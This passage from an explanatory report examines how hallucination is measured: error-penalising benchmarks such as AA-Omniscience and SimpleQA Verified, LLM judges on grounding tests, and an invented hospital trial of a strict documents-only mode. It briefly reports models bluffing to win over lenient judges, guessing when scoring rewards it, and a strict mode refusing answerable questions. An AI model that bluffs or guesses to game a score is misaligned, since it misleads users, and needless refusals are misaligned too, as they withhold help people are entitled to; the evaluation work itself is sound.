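Another suggestion is to keep the scoring unchanged and also report how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, as Humanity's Last Exam does. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model could be perfectly calibrated while giving only wrong answers, if it stated 0% confidence in each. It could also answer everything correctly at 0% confidence and get the worst possible calibration score. Calibration helps software that applies a confidence threshold, but it doesn't measure how many wrong answers reach the reader.

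### Benchmarks that penalize errors

The largest current test with an error penalty is probably AA-Omniscience, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced at Artificial Analysis. Its original version had 6,000 questions on 42 subjects in fields such as law, health and software, and models answered without documents or tools. As *Beyond Confidence* (2026) quotes the prompt, it tells the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than a wrong answer, but doesn't say by how much. The main score is

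100 × (right − wrong) / all questions,

which amounts to λ = 1. A model that always abstained would score 0, and at launch that would have put it fourth of 36.

The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right:

wrong / (partly right + wrong + abstained).

The hallucination rate leaves out right answers, so it differs from selective error, the share of wrong answers among those given. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and GPT-5 had one of 81%. Haiku got 16% of the questions right and GPT-5 got 39%, so Haiku answered about 22% of all questions wrongly and GPT-5 about 49%. Leaving out partly right answers, 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, against 56% for GPT-5. Haiku got fewer questions right and abstained much more often, but the answers it did give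 were no more reliable. This is why methods need to be compared at matched coverage.

Scores have risen steeply. The best model at launch, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 48 on a revised version that has 3,000 questions and gives slightly lower scores on average, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). High accuracy doesn't always come with a low hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy in November, behind Claude Fable 5.2, but a hallucination rate of 59%. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%. If a model got 60% of the questions right (an invented figure), a rate of 59% would mean it answered 24% of all questions wrong.

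Kalai and colleagues worry that a separate test of this kind has little influence compared with the main rankings. Artificial Analysis has partly addressed this concern by including the test in its overall index, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for the hallucination rate. The 5% weight discourages guessing more than its size suggests. If the invented model answers 60% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 59%, one more guess raises its index score only if the guess is at least 83% likely to be right. But the test is only one of nine evaluations in the index, and most of the others reward only success.

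SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up selection of SimpleQA questions, takes a milder approach. It uses an F1 score that combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those attempted. If c is the share of all questions answered correctly and A the share attempted, the formula simplifies to

F = 2c/(1 + A),

and an extra guess raises F whenever its chance of being right is above F/2. A model with a score of 60% therefore gains from any guess above 30% confidence. The score penalizes wild guesses, but it would never favour the caution that a hospital wants for doses.

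### Grounding benchmarks and their judges

None of these tests supplies documents, so they can't measure a documents-only mode. The FACTS grounding benchmark, described in the first section, does supply them. A newer test, GDP.pdf, has 100 tasks in ten fields, each of which requires an answer grounded in a long PDF. In October 2026, Muse Wonder Full scored highest of the models that Artificial Analysis measured, but it passed only 33% of the tasks. A response has to satisfy every item in a grading rubric, so it can fail by leaving something out as well as by inventing something.

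Both benchmarks use a language model as the judge. The judge typically receives the documents, the question and the reply, and fails the reply if it finds any claim without support. The judges in the original FACTS study passed roughly a third to a half of the bad replies. Kalai and colleagues add that judges sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. A benchmark with such a judge can reward bluffing.

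Judge errors also distort comparisons between two settings. Let m be the share of ungrounded replies that the judge passes and f the share of grounded replies that it rejects. Then

measured difference = (1 − m − f) × true difference.

In an invented example, a strict mode cuts ungrounded replies from 20 in 100 to 2 in 100, and the judge misses 40% of ungrounded replies and wrongly flags 5% of grounded ones. With the mode off, the judge flags 12 of the 20 ungrounded replies and 4 of the 80 grounded ones, or 16 in total. With the mode on, it flags about 6. The measured improvement is about 10 percentage points, but the true improvement is 18.

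If the hospital has people label a sample of replies, it can estimate m and f and correct for them. It should take a sample from each setting, because a strict mode changes how replies are written. For instance, a judge may find quotations easier to check than paraphrases, in which case part of the measured improvement would come from easier judging.

### Testing the mode as a switch

A benchmark score describes a model with one set of instructions. The direct way for the hospital to learn what strict mode changes is to ask the same system the same questions, once with the mode off and once with it on. The model version and document collection have to stay the same, or they could cause the difference.

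The test should include some questions that tempt the system to break the rule. The hospital could use 400 questions in four groups. In the first group, the documents contain the answers. In the second, the testers remove the document that has the answer. In the third, they change a number in a test copy of the file, such as a maximum from 4,000 mg to 3,100 mg, so they can tell when the system answers from memory. The fourth group consists of tasks that need more than the documents, such as listing possible objections to the hospital's own dosing policy. All counts in the table are invented.

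| Group | Mode off | Mode on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 questions the documents answer | 184 right, 16 wrong | 176 right, 6 wrong, 18 withheld |
| 100 questions with the document removed | 45 right, 40 wrong, 15 withheld | 5 right, 7 wrong, 88 withheld |
| 50 questions with a changed number | 38 give the changed number, 12 the remembered one | 46 give the changed number, 3 the remembered one, 1 withheld |
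| 50 tasks beyond the documents | 41 done usefully | 6 done usefully |

The totals for the first group hide what happened to individual questions, so the hospital should also compare the two replies to each question:

| | Right with mode on | Wrong with mode on | Withheld with mode on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 184 right with mode off | 172 | 1 | 11 |
| 16 wrong with mode off | 4 | 5 | 7 |

The mode prevented 11 errors, 4 by correcting the answer and 7 by withholding it, and it caused 1 new error. If the mode had no effect on errors, a split as uneven as 11 to 1 would occur less than 1% of the time. The mode also withheld 11 right answers, which count as false refusals because the documents contained the information needed to answer.

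With the document removed, the mode should withhold every answer. It prevented a net 33 errors and lost 40 right answers. The hospital chose to accept that loss, so those 40 should not count as false refusals. The 5 right answers it still gave are faults because they came from memory or guessing, even though a pharmacist would have been glad of them.

The changed numbers measure leakage more cleanly. The system gave the remembered number 12 times out of 50 with the mode off and 3 times out of 50 with it on, so the mode reduced leakage but didn't stop it. In the last group, the hospital lost 35 of 41 useful replies. Pharmacists who need such help would have to turn the mode off or use another tool.

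On the first two groups together, the mode lost 48 right answers and avoided 43 wrong ones, so it is worth using if λ is above about 1.1. A hospital would surely set λ higher for doses. But the result depends on the mix of questions, so the hospital should weight each group by how often that kind of question occurs in its own records. Documents are probably missing for far fewer than one question in three.

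If a mode only withholds answers, the hospital should also compare it with a simple confidence score. It can do this by leaving the mode off and using the score to withhold the same number of answers. If the score prevents as many errors, the mode has no advantage over it.

Published studies have run parts of this test. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check is a kind of strict mode, and they ran the same questions with it on and off. They had no documents, so they couldn't measure leakage. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) uses the same 50 items to compare several ways of making three older OpenAI models abstain. With an instruction to abstain, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never answered when they should have abstained, but they refused 10% of the items they could have answered. Adding another mechanism to the instruction reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of unwarranted answers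 from 6% to 4%, a difference of one item.

Nobody seems to have published a test of a commercial product's strict setting that reports all four counts: errors prevented, false refusals, leaked memory and lost tasks. Anyone with access to the product could run one with a few hundred questions, though grading the replies would take some days of expert time.

### Why one run is not enough

The test above runs each question once per setting, which is enough to estimate averages. Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times on a sample of models and found that the overall scores barely changed, so they use a single run. Individual answers can still change from one run to the next even when the average is stable.

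*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently 18 models answered 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and with four tries they got at least one right answer in every family. When a family counted only if the model was consistently right across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. The best model scored 92.4% on this measure. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest model had an 80-point gap between the share of families it got right at least once and the share it got right consistently.

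These figures probably overstate how unreliable models are in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries, and 73% of the wrong answers involved reading images. A hospital that asks about text should see fewer failures, but the reason for repeating questions still holds.

Suppose a system gets 97% of answers right in a single run. It might have a 3% chance of failing on each question, so it would answer a given question correctly ten times in a row only 74% of the time. Or it might always be right on 97% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. Both can produce the same score in a single run, but they call for different remedies. Developers could find and fix the questions the system always gets wrong, and could catch occasional failures by asking each question twice and comparing the answers.

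Running each test question several times is especially important for refusals, because people who are refused tend to ask again. If a strict mode withholds a dangerous answer 90% of the time, and the attempts are independent, a pharmacist who asks three times has a 27% chance of getting it at least once. A test that runs each question once would show only the 90% refusal rate.

The number of test runs needed depends on the maximum failure rate promised. By the calculation used earlier for graded answers, the hospital would need 2,995 failure-free runs to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. It should vary the wording across runs, since pharmacists won't all type the same sentence, and repeat the runs when the vendor changes the model or its settings. Two published results for GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA show how much such details can matter. *Why Language Models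 Hallucinate* reports an abstention rate of 52%, while a later run by Kalai and colleagues gave 63%.
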